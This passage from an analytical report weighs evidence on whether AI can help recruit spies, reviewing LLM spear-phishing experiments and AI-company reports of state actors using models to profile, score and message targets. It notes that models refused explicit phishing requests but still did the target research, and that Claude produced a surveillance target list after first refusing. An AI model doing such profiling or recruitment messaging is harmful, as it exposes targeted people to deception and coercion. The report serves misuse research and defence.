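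Researchers could test part of this without asking anyone to commit a crime. A model could score volunteers' posts for money trouble or resentment, and the researchers could then make everyone the same harmless but slightly improper offer, such as payment for breaking a minor rule in a staged task. If high scorers accepted much more often than low scorers, the scores would predict an action and not just a trait. The researchers would also have to compare the model with a simple rule based on people's jobs and ages, since the Facebook income study found that such basic facts predicted income almost as well as years of posts.

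## Spear-phishing experiments: does automated research on a target work?

Researchers have come closest to testing a recruiter's approach by sending people deceptive emails and counting who falls for them. *Phishing* is the use of such messages to get people to open a link or hand over a password, and *spear-phishing* tailors the message to one recipient. If a language model looks up each recipient before writing, the experiment tests two parts of a recruiter's job together, collecting facts about a person from open data and getting that person to respond. The experiments on inferring motives did not include contacting anyone.

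In phishing experiments, everyone on the list gets an email whatever the model finds, so the research affects the wording of the message but not the choice of recipient. A high click rate would be evidence that automated research makes an approach more effective, but not that a model can tell which people are worth approaching.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, name Julian Hazell as one of the first to try spear-phishing with language models. In 2023 he had models write emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament, using facts from Wikipedia, but he didn't send them. Hazell showed that a tailored email could be written for a few cents, but not that anyone would respond to it. Few potential recruits have a Wikipedia page, so the same source wouldn't work for most of them.

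### Four kinds of email to 101 people

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent spear-phishing emails to 101 people. They recruited the participants mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, but they didn't know that the emails would be phishing or that the researchers would record who opened a link.

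An agent running GPT-4o searched the web for each person in the two AI groups. It usually stopped after two to five sources and wrote a profile covering things such as the person's interests, work and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write an email. In one group, a researcher checked the profile and email and could correct them before the email went out.

| Type of email | People | Opened the link |
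|---|---|---|
| Control: a spam email, lightly adapted | 26 | 3 (12%) |
| Written by human experts | 24 | 13 (54%) |
| Researched and written by AI | 26 | 14 (54%) |
| The same, with human corrections | 25 | 14 (56%) |

The counts in the table are the ones that fit the paper's unrounded percentages. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates. Kim and colleagues, who had volunteers judge emails that agents wrote about them, reported a click rate of up to 47 percent.

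Human correction made almost no difference to the result. The researchers changed the text of 48 percent of the emails in that group, but three-quarters of the changes affected only a word or a few words. They corrected the research in only 8 percent of cases.

Heiding and colleagues rated 88 percent of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8 percent described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4 percent described the wrong person. These are good results for a fully automatic search, but the participants had made it easier by stating their affiliation and field when they signed up, for example that they studied computer science at Stanford. The researchers gave the agent this information, which they say made the right person easy to identify even when the name was common. A recruiter who started from a CV would have the same advantage, but one who started from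 a broker's record with a name and a credit rating could expect more mix-ups.

To estimate how much work the agent saved, the researchers did the same job by hand for four people. Researching each person took about 23 minutes, and writing the email took another 10. When the agent did everything, each email cost about four cents. A researcher who checked and corrected the agent's work spent under three minutes on each email.

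The models never refused to research anyone. Most did refuse when the researchers openly asked for a phishing email, though this didn't stop the study. Heiding and colleagues suspect that safety training works less well when a model acts as an agent with tools. A simpler explanation is that the research requests looked harmless, as they did in the profiling experiments. The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

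### What the small study can and can't show

The researchers conclude that the AI emails performed on par with those of human experts, but the study was too small to show that the two are equally good. The fully automated group had only 26 people, so its 54 percent rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 35 to 73 percent. The true gap between the AI and the experts could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

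The expert and AI emails both clearly beat the control email, but the control was poor. It advertised a $320 research workshop that began on 1 February 2024, while the sample expert and AI emails had application deadlines in November 2024. If all the emails went out at about the same time, the control email invited people to pay for a workshop that had started months earlier. Many people would ignore that even if they trusted the sender.

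The experts' email is more informative. The experts sent everyone in their group the same message, which invited students from any field to apply for research positions. To write it, they needed to know only that the group consisted of students and researchers. It did as well as the emails that the AI had tailored to each person, so a relevant offer may have been enough, and the study doesn't show that detailed profiles produced any extra clicks.

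In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting mistake extended the link over the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients opened the link, compared with five of the other 13. The larger link may have attracted attention, or some people may have opened it by accident. The groups are so small that the difference could easily be chance. But if the mistake did add clicks, correctly formatted expert emails would have done worse than the AI's, and the profiles might have helped after all.

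The participants' own explanations are also some evidence that the profiles helped. Of those in the AI groups who explained their reaction, about 40 percent said that personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20 percent for the expert email and zero for the control. People don't always know why they clicked, but they evidently noticed the details and mostly took them as a good sign.

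The 54 percent figure may be too low for people who read the email. Only 60 of the 101 participants either opened a link or claimed their gift card within a week, so some of the others may not have checked their inbox. But all the participants had signed up to receive emails from a research project, so an offer of research work would hardly have surprised them. An engineer who gets an unexpected email from a stranger would probably be more cautious.

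### A field experiment on 7,741 university staff

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger experiment at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular security training. They started with only work email addresses. A program entered each address into a search engine and downloaded the first five results. Language models then picked out the relevant facts, wrote a profile, chose one of several invented senders and wrote an email from that sender. The steps were fixed, so the models couldn't search further when they found something promising.

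The search found public information on 4,010 of the 7,741 employees, or 52 percent. The other 3,731 received only generic emails. A search like this would probably find fewer people at a defence contractor. A more thorough search, or one that began with names, would find more.

Most of the people with public information received an AI-personalised email. One hundred received an email from a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, who spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. The generic emails were a request to change a password, written by a person, and an invitation to a staff survey, written by GPT-4o.

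| Type of email | Delivered | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

The paper reports a click rate of 10.0 percent for the AI-personalised emails because it divides by the number sent instead of the number delivered. It also says that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, describes the increase as threefold in one place and 2.4-fold in another.

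All of these comparisons somewhat overstate the AI's advantage, because most of the generic emails went to people about whom the search had found nothing. Only 3.6 percent of those people clicked the link, and some may have been inactive or away. A fairer baseline is the group of randomly chosen people with public information who received a generic email, of whom 32 out of 547 (5.9 percent) clicked. The click rate for AI-personalised emails was about 1.8 times as high as that.

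This is still a clear improvement, and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the emails differed in subject as well as in personal detail. The personalised ones were mostly about conferences, seminars and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. Staff had seen similar password emails in earlier training. Czybik and colleagues didn't send a standard conference invitation with no personal details, which might have closed part of the gap. In the Heiding study, the experts' single email did as well as the tailored ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from researching the targets.

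### Longer profiles, fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues divided people into three groups by the length of the profile that the AI had written about them, and found that, roughly, the longer the profile, the less the research helped. The last column of this table combines the results for their two generic emails.

| Length of profile | Opened an AI-personalised email | Opened a generic email |
|---|---|---|
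| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

Personalisation more than doubled the click rate among people with short profiles. It added less than a percentage point among people with long profiles, but so few of them received generic emails that a benefit of about four points could have gone undetected.

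Czybik and colleagues blame the models, arguing that when a model had a lot of material, it paraphrased more and strayed from the facts, so the email felt less personal. Their measurements fit this explanation, but the differences are small. The typical email reused 17 percent of the words in a long profile and 18 percent of the words in a shorter one, a gap that hardly seems enough to halve the click rate.

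A better explanation may be who the recipients were. A university employee with a long public profile is often an established academic, who probably gets dubious conference invitations every week and has learned to delete them. The generic emails weren't about conferences, which would also explain why these people clicked on them about as often as everyone else. The researchers had no data on age or seniority, so they couldn't check this.

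Either way, the result should worry a recruiter who plans to rely on rich profiles, because the people an agent can find most about may also hear from strangers most often. A few correct facts seem to have been enough for the others, which is more encouraging for a recruiter targeting people who share little online. But the models needed some facts to work with, and they had none for almost half the staff.

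### The human expert's advantage

The human expert, who spent seven minutes on each email, got more than twice as many clicks as the AI while using the same kind of information. With 99 emails, the expert's true rate could be between about 16 and 33 percent, but even the bottom of that range is well above the AI's result. The expert presumably had a better sense of which facts would interest the recipient. One person wrote all the expert emails, though, and another expert might have done better or worse.

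This seems to contradict the Heiding study, in which AI and experts did equally well. The most likely reason is that the two studies used different models. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of its time. Czybik and colleagues ran much smaller models on their own hardware, partly to protect the employees' privacy and partly because they assumed an attacker would want to avoid being noticed by an AI company. In a small trial with people who had consented, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the small models did.

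There is no reason to treat the human result as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, although Czybik and colleagues do. A stronger model could read more than five pages and spend longer on each person than the expert, who had a seven-minute limit, so it might do better. The experiment is good evidence about cheap models that anyone can run privately, but much weaker evidence about the best models available now.

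The conditions also affected the click rate. A week before the first emails, the university told all staff that a phishing exercise was coming and asked them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had received no warning clicked more often. The emails also bypassed the university's spam filter, which could have raised the rate, but in a separate test the filter caught only one of 3,949 emails. A recruiter's targets would rarely be warned a week ahead, although staff with security clearances may have received warnings for years.

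The personalised AI emails cost about three cents each, or about $120 for all 4,010 people with public information, and each took about 45 seconds to produce on a single graphics processor. The expert needed nearly 12 hours to produce 100. Automation was less likely than the expert to get any one person to respond, but it could reach 40 times as many people for the price of a few hours of skilled work.

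That suits a criminal who wants to break into a university's network, because one careless employee out of thousands may be enough. A recruiter usually can't use just anyone who responds. If an intelligence service needs one of the five people who work on a particular radar, then at a 10 percent response rate it will probably hear from none of them. It would do better to have an officer spend a week on each person, perhaps with an AI agent collecting the facts.

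### Which details people find convincing

Neither experiment varied only the amount of personal information. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) came closer. The researchers asked 180 American workers for details about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails to each of them, at four levels of detail, each adding to the one before. Participants, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. A few emails failed to generate, which left 1,436 ratings.

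| Details given to the model | Would open the link | Average rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% | 56.6 |
| Plus name and job title | 36.4% | 59.5 |
| Plus job responsibilities | 36.3% | 60.7 |
| Plus a coworker and a shared project | 43.0% | 64.3 |

On average, each extra level raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28 percent. Odds are the chance of choosing the link divided by the chance of not choosing it, so the chance itself rose by less than 28 percent. Only the highest level was clearly better than the lowest on this measure, and adding responsibilities to a name and job title made no visible difference.

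A recruiter can often get someone's employer, job title and responsibilities from a CV. The details that mattered most in the study, a coworker's name and the subject of their joint project, are harder to find. They may be public for academics, because papers list their authors, but the employer of someone who does secret work may want to hide the project. The study can't show how often an agent would find such details, because the participants typed them in.

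Some emails still didn't fit their targets, because GPT-4o used a participant's real job but invented a scenario around it. One participant who doesn't use lesson plans got an email about them, and another got an email from an events team that their employer doesn't have. When participants explained their reactions to the most and least convincing emails, they mentioned personal relevance 329 times. A third of those comments were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. Many participants also found it odd to receive certain requests by email when colleagues would have used Teams or the telephone.

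These mistakes matter more for an agent that does its own research. The model already makes errors when it invents a story, and the research would add others, such as a job the person has left or facts about someone with the same name. A recruiter who gets a target's job wrong may lose their trust and reveal that somebody has been looking into them, a risk that a generic email doesn't carry.

Accurate details also made participants less likely to say they would report the email. Among those who wouldn't open the link, the share who would report it fell from 37 percent at the lowest level of detail to 28 percent at the highest, while the share who would delete it rose. Fewer participants also rejected the detailed emails, so reports fell from about 25 to 16 percent of all responses. The FBI learned about the fake consulting firms largely from people who reported suspicious offers, so even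 a modest drop in reports could help an operation last longer.

These results come from a survey about phishing in which people said what they would do, without a real inbox or a real employer. The 43 percent is therefore no guide to how many would click in practice. The differences between levels are more trustworthy, since everyone rated all four under the same conditions. However, Francia and colleagues didn't control who the emails seemed to come from, and in most emails at the highest level, the sender mentioned the coworker by name. That familiar name may have had more effect than the description of the project.

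### Writing from social media posts

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had language models write emails based on the captions and pictures from 200 randomly chosen public Instagram accounts. The emails drew on each person's interests, relationships, mood or recent events. They found that 10 to 15 posts were enough, because later posts added little new information.

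The emails used little of what the models had found. A typical account mentioned eight or nine different people, places, organisations and so on. A typical email named between 17 and 50, most of which the model had made up, and included only one or two details from the person's own posts, such as an interest in music or a recent trip. The study therefore shows that a model can make a message sound personal with very few facts, but not that the model understood the person.

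The researchers compared about 18,000 of these emails with 4,000 real phishing messages. Participants in a user study rated the AI emails higher on all eight qualities measured and found them less suspicious. Ordinary phishing is a low standard, since much of it is crude and goes to millions of people. The team sent none of its emails to the account holders whose posts the models had read, so the study doesn't show how those people would have reacted.

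Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues include frustration with an employer among the moods that a message could exploit. Of these phishing studies, theirs comes closest to a recruiter's interest in motives. But they tested only the writing, and writing a sympathetic message to someone who has complained about work is much easier than judging whether the complaint reflects a lasting grievance.

They also cite an older finding that information from a person's social network raised the success rate of phishing from 16 to 72 percent, a far bigger effect than the one in Braunschweig. Together with the results on coworkers, this suggests that knowing whom someone trusts may be more useful than knowing many facts about them. An agent can often find a person's friends and colleagues from open data, but a recruiter can't easily impersonate one of them for long, because the target may mention the conversation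 when they next meet the real person.

### From a click to recruitment

A person who opens a link thinking it leads to a conference or a job spends a second or two and doesn't agree to anything. Heiding and colleagues didn't measure what people did after clicking. They found no credible figure for the share of clicks that would earn a criminal money, so they used one from online marketing, where 0.6 to 7.9 percent of website visits lead to a sale or a similar result. Their claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on that assumption and on an assumed gain of $136 from each successful attack.

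Automation would also save a recruiter a smaller share of the work than it saves a criminal. A criminal's main work is finding people and writing to them, and automation removes most of it. An intelligence service spends much of its officers' time and its money after the first message, and the risk of arrest also comes later. If the first message cost a few cents instead of taking half an hour to prepare, the service could write to more people, but it would still have to deal with everyone who answered.

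Some phishers also ask for a password. Typing one in is more deliberate than opening a link, but office workers do it every day, and the victim believes the request is genuine.

Knowingly spying is very different from clicking a phishing link. Ana Montes must have understood that she risked prison each time she passed secrets to Cuba. A recruit like her has to keep choosing to spy, hide it from friends and colleagues, and keep doing the job well. Click rates can't predict who would do that. Clicking might even count against someone, because a person who opens a stranger's link without checking it may be too careless for secret work.

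But many recruits don't know who they are really working for. Gregg Bergersen didn't, nor, as far as anyone knows, did the men who wrote reports for Dickson Yeo. Many of the people Russia hires for odd jobs in Europe don't know either. Like the people in a phishing experiment, these recruits respond to an offer that isn't what it seems.

The offers in these emails also resemble those used in recruitment. The experts' email in the Heiding study invited people to apply for research positions, and the sample AI email praised the recipient's recent paper and proposed a research collaboration. A fake consulting firm that asks a former official to write a paper on US-China relations sends much the same message, but offers a fee. For this kind of recruitment, a click is a real first step, so the experiments are fairly good evidence that an AI agent could produce convincing opening messages cheaply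 and in large numbers. They are weaker evidence that researching each person would work better than sending a well-chosen standard offer.

Even a deceived recruit has to do much more than click a link. Someone who accepts a consulting job must exchange messages with the client, spend hours or days on a report, and accept payment, perhaps in cryptocurrency. Each step gives them time to think, look up the company or ask a colleague. When the client asks for more privileged material, the recruit has a strong reason to wonder who wants it. Some will stop there, some will report the request, and others may carry on without asking, which is partly why recruiters begin with harmless work.

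A disposable operative may have only one job to do, so fewer of these later steps apply. A man who agrees to photograph a railway for €50 could read the message and finish the job in an afternoon. A phishing experiment is closer to his case than to anything Montes did, although he still has to leave the house and may well guess that the job is illegal. Researching him would probably add little, because advertising the job would be easier.

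## Reports of AI profiling in actual use

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published reports on state-linked users who had used the companies' models to research, profile or write to particular people. The reports draw on the users' own requests, so they are the best public evidence of how intelligence services and their contractors use AI. They are much weaker evidence of results, because a company can read a message that its model drafted but often can't tell whether the user sent it or how anyone reacted.

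Outsiders can't read the logs, so they have to trust the company's account of who the user was and what they wanted. Each company also chooses which cases to publish and has an interest in looking vigilant. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the cases the company considers most notable and novel, so their number doesn't show how common the practice is. An intelligence service that ran an open model on its own computers wouldn't appear in these reports. Even so, the logs are better evidence than a leaked sales brochure, which contains only a vendor's claims about its product, or an official statement without details.

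### An attempt to recruit informants in Syria

One of Anthropic's cases comes closer to AI-assisted targeting than any of the experiments or court cases. A user of Claude, Anthropic's model, was looking for people in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. The fighters had recently joined the new Syrian army, and the Chinese government regards their units as terrorist groups. Anthropic believes the operation was aligned with the Chinese government and, with low confidence, that a contractor ran it for state security.

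The user copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, using software unconnected to Claude. Claude then turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, matched identities across platforms and mapped people's connections. It also picked out people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment, and scored candidates on how approachable they seemed. The user was particularly interested in people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that a recruiter could use those relatives as leverage only with help from China's domestic security services.

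The user didn't speak Arabic. Claude wrote the opening messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and advised the user during the conversations. The operation was planned to last several days. The user also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert and check whether the messages were convincing. Some of the approaches included an offer to pay for information about the units. Claude then formatted the results, which Anthropic suspects were for a case officer.

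Claude therefore helped with linking accounts, inferring motives, ranking candidates and making contact. No experiment has covered so many steps at once. But Anthropic doesn't report how many people Claude profiled, how many the user approached or whether anyone agreed to inform. Some people evidently replied, since Claude translated what they wrote, but those replies could just as well have been refusals. We also don't know whether the people Claude scored as approachable were more willing to talk than others in the same groups.

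The search was probably easier than looking for an insider, because the candidates had already gathered in groups that the user was monitoring. Many people in Syria are short of money after years of war, so signs of financial stress may not have narrowed the list much. The messages may not have been open data, because outsiders can't normally read WhatsApp groups without joining, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the user got in.

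A person also seems to have directed the work throughout, using Claude more as a team of assistants than as an agent left to finish the job. Anthropic's main claim is that Claude made up for the user's lack of Arabic and specialist staff. This is plausible, and it matters because a service could now give such a job to a contractor who couldn't have done it before. But the claim is about the skills and staff the work requires, and it doesn't show that Claude judged people better than an experienced officer would have.

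Claude declined several requests, including some for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale, but it did much of the profiling and wrote the recruitment messages. Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't say how long the operation had been running by then.

### Offers of paid consulting

OpenAI has found two operations that resemble the fake consultancies in the FBI's cases. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small group of users, probably in China, who posed as staff of a Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting. They had ChatGPT draft emails inviting US state officials, and policy analysts in business and finance, to give paid advice. One user uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American in Shanghai so that ChatGPT could tailor the email.

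That user had already chosen the target, so ChatGPT only had to adapt the wording, as the models did in the phishing experiments. Some of the group's other requests were closer to spotting. The users asked which states had the most federal officials, which online forums finance professionals and job seekers used, and what interested certain presenters at Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. The answers might have helped a recruiter decide where to look, but they came from sources that anyone could search. OpenAI doesn't mention any request about a person's debts or grievances.

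OpenAI couldn't establish whether the users had sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone replied. It describes recruitment only as a possible aim, because some of the requests looked like ordinary business invitations.

An earlier case had a clearer purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes users who claimed to work for a European news outlet and a Turkish consultancy. They had ChatGPT translate an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview about US economic policy and offers to pay for classified documents. OpenAI doesn't know whether anyone received these offers. Judging by the users' requests, few of the people they wrote to answered.

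The same users drafted marketing material claiming that they used machine learning and automated data collection to find influential people on social media, and that they recruited intelligence sources. OpenAI could link them to only nine accounts on X and one website. It saw one of those accounts write publicly to a researcher, but people can easily find researchers on X without machine learning. The users may have made the marketing claims to impress a client.

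In both cases, OpenAI mostly saw AI used for translation and copywriting. Similarly, the operators of the websites the FBI seized used AI to generate photographs of their supposed staff. The Syrian case is the only one of the three in which a company saw its model used to help decide whom to approach.

### Research before a hack

Hacking groups also use models to research people, but they want the target to open a file or give away a password, so the target doesn't have to be willing to help. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes four groups that used Google's Gemini model this way.

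| Group | What it used Gemini to find or write | What Google saw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UNC6418, origin unknown | Email addresses and account credentials | Phishing against all of these accounts, focused on Ukraine and the defence sector |
| Temp.HEX, based in China | Details about individuals, including some in Pakistan, and about separatist groups | A campaign that included similar targets in Pakistan |
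| APT42, backed by Iran | Official email addresses, and a persona to suit a target's biography | No specific attack reported |
| UNC2970, backed by North Korea | Defence and cybersecurity companies, technical jobs and salaries | No specific attack reported |

Google disabled the accounts and other assets it linked to all four groups. UNC2970 often poses as a corporate recruiter, so its first message could look much like one from a fake consultancy. An AI company that sees its model write a flattering job offer may be unable to tell whether the sender wants to hack the recipient's computer or recruit them as a source. That usually becomes clear only when the sender asks for something.

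The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* from Google Threat Intelligence Group describes users who asked models to map the staff hierarchies of large companies, especially in finance, security and human resources. One user tried to find the exact make and model of a target's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it. A staff hierarchy would also be useful to a recruiter, but the type of computer would matter mainly to a hacker.

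Hackers have also begun to automate the choice of targets. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a group whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. The group explored using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to read web pages, compile a list of people to email and write something likely to interest each of them. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the group had built such a system. Anthropic reports that by 2026 a group it links to Russian espionage was using AI to gather public information and build lists of phishing targets, many of them in Ukraine's government and armed forces.

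A list of people worth hacking could help an intelligence service work out who is willing to spy, although the list itself doesn't identify them. The Russian group exported whole mailboxes and copied private WhatsApp conversations. Messages like these could reveal the debts and resentments that people keep out of public posts, and a language model could search them quickly. A service that used stolen messages would no longer be working from open data, and its judgments would probably be much better. None of the companies reports that anyone has used stolen messages to choose recruits.

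### Lists of dissidents and critics

Governments that monitor dissidents have used AI to pick a few people out of a large population. An Iranian unit had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and selected 39 opposition accounts to watch. Anthropic doesn't say whether the accounts were well chosen. A recruiter who wanted to narrow a search that far would have a harder task, because people who oppose a government online usually write about it, whereas someone who might agree to spy has no reason to write anything that shows it.

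Chinese users have gone further and had Claude look for leverage. Anthropic banned a group of accounts that compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Each dossier had to cover the person's activities related to China, any scandals and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", a Communist Party term for weaknesses that officials can exploit. The Chinese authorities who deal with religious groups try to win people over as well as pressure them, so some of this information could have helped with recruitment. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone approached the people in the dossiers.

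The office behind the dossiers had replaced many teams of analysts and was producing thousands of investigations a month. At 2,000 a month, one person checking them full-time would have about five minutes for each. A template that requires a weakness for every target may also lead a model to present something trivial as leverage. Nobody has published an error rate for the dossiers.

A Chinese police academy student used Claude to name ten private citizens as targets for what the authorities call "control", which can mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring (Axios, *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). Claude refused one request in that operation but later produced the list.

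Other users wanted information that wasn't public. Two people apparently linked to Chinese government bodies asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of China and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI says the model returned only public information, which answered neither question. A more capable model might have found clues that ChatGPT missed, but it couldn't have found unpublished records such as bank transfers. Private debts and resentment, which a recruiter might look for, are often missing from public data too.

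Profiling can also serve persuasion. In an operation that Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator used Claude to profile 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists for a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. In June 2025, OpenAI described a Chinese influence operation that sought help collecting social media profiles and analysing people's characteristics and affiliations. These users wanted to know what might sway people or how to group them. A recruiter would want some of the same information, but persuading a politician to share a foreign government's view is different from recruiting them to work for it.

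People whom Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, carried out the most elaborate impersonation. They collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They also used Claude to imitate a real activist's style, based on about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, and to hold political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an impersonator. The operators used nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people.

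Anthropic uses the phrase "recruit inside Iran" in its title for the case, but it identifies no recruits and doesn't explain what they would have done. Most of the activity it describes is propaganda. The impersonation is more relevant to recruitment, because people who know an activist mainly through Telegram may have few chances to find out in person that they were talking to an impostor.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. In nearly all of Anthropic's surveillance cases, the targets belonged to communities that the same governments had watched for years, and the governments used AI to work through those groups faster. The cases are therefore weaker evidence that AI can help recruiters than the number of dossiers suggests, because a recruiter looking for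 a disgruntled official in a foreign ministry would need AI to find someone nobody had thought of.

### Products that claim to classify people

Some companies build profiling systems to sell to governments. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build one for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an intelligence vendor with ties to Israel and Singapore. The operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time, and Claude estimated each author's location, demographic group and political leaning and rated its confidence in each estimate. The system sorted people in Iran and the Persian Gulf region into six groups, including clergy, military and young people, and labelled some users abroad as supporters or opponents of the government.

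A leaked S2T brochure supports part of this account. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, reported in 2023 that the brochure was among files from the Colombian military. It advertised a service that used fake accounts to enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collect members' names and eventually break into their devices. Anthropic says the brochure closely matches what it saw, and it also found more than 255 fake accounts being prepared. The two sources are independent, so S2T probably intended to sell such a service. But Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later steps against real people.

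Neither source includes a test of whether the classifications were correct. A confidence rating is the model's own estimate, and it can be high even when the label is wrong. Validating the product would require comparing its labels with people's own statements about their politics and background, ideally without the vendor's involvement. The closest evidence is the experiment by Lee and colleagues on Americans' party preferences, but Iranians have good reason to hide their political views online, so posts from Iran may be a less reliable guide.

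S2T's system produced briefings for officials that gave the average sentiment for each Gulf nationality. Errors about individuals can partly cancel out in an average, so a customer might not notice if the labels were often wrong. A recruiter depends on the label for a particular person, and a wrong label could lead them to approach a loyal supporter of the government instead of an opponent.

Other sales material is even harder to assess. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that one user wanted promotional text for a tool that would supposedly scan six social media platforms for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content. Another user wrote a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs travelled. The proposal didn't define "high-risk", so nobody could test whether the system's warnings were correct.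 OpenAI couldn't confirm that a government had used either product.

Both users had ChatGPT write about a surveillance system rather than run one. The user behind the Syrian operation also had Claude draft bids and brochures for government clients. Language models make it easy to write a convincing description of a product that may barely exist, which is another reason to distrust such material without independent tests. These vendors promise to sort people by politics, group or risk, but none is known to claim that its product can predict who would agree to spy.

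### What officials say

Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's counterintelligence chief, said in April 2026 that AI had made online recruitment "even easier". According to Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment' that targets cleared workers* (2026), he added that intelligence officers can use AI to automate conversations, which removes the language mistakes that used to make people suspicious. The article is an AI-generated summary that misspells his name, so its paraphrases may not be exact.

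The Syrian case supports Rozhavsky's point about language, since a user with no Arabic could write in a local dialect, but it doesn't show that a model can run the whole conversation by itself. Rozhavsky has a reason to sound alarming, because he wants workers and companies to report suspicious contacts to the FBI. He said that a person who asks someone to write a white paper or consult is "usually a foreign intelligence officer or one of their agents". That can't be true of experts in general, who get plenty of genuine offers, so the remark is better read as advice to people with security clearances than as an estimate of how often such requests come from foreign intelligence.

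Semafor linked the June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes agencies to concern that China was using AI to flood recruitment sites with deceptive offers. The agencies' bulletin doesn't mention AI, so the source of that claim is unclear. If the claim is right, AI is helping recruiters advertise to more people, not choose among them.

Alexander Bortnikov, the director of Russia's FSB, says Ukraine uses AI to search the internet for people who might carry out sabotage and terrorist attacks in Russia, according to the Russian broadcaster TVC. This would be a case of AI selecting people from data, but TVC reports no example or evidence. It does describe people being approached through online games, dating platforms and websites that promise quick money, but none of these methods requires AI to find them.

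Bortnikov is describing a wartime enemy, and it also suits the FSB to blame sabotage by young Russians on Ukrainian technology rather than on poverty or opposition to the war. In the Syrian case, someone used a commercial model to score possible informants, so Bortnikov's claim is technically plausible. It still needs evidence, such as a captured list of candidates or a Ukrainian recruiter's files.

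### What happens after a ban

OpenAI and Anthropic banned the accounts in the cases they investigated, and all three companies say they share information or strengthen their safeguards after such discoveries. A user banned by one company may still have access to other models. Klein told Axios that some groups had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement became too much trouble.

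In Mali, a consultant for the security authorities used Claude to design a system that would intercept communications on the country's mobile networks and compile dossiers. Claude helped write the software but didn't analyse the dossiers, so the authorities no longer needed it once the system was built. The government eventually ran the system locally with other models.

The users in Anthropic's surveillance cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, rather than the company's most powerful models, to profile people in bulk and write to them in a foreign language. If open models can do the same work, a careful intelligence service has little reason to send its list of possible recruits through an American company's servers. The users in these reports may therefore be the less careful ones, or contractors without the equipment to run their own model.

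## Arithmetic and expert argument: searching for rare people

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could see some of the people users had singled out, but not how many of them would have agreed to help. Nobody else has published that number either. It depends on how rare willing people are, how many of them a method finds, and how often the method picks out someone unwilling by mistake.

### A worked example

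Let b be the *base rate*, the share of a population who would agree if asked. Let R be the method's recall, the share of those people whom it flags. Let F be its *false-positive rate*, the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Precision, the share of flagged people who would agree, is then:

Precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

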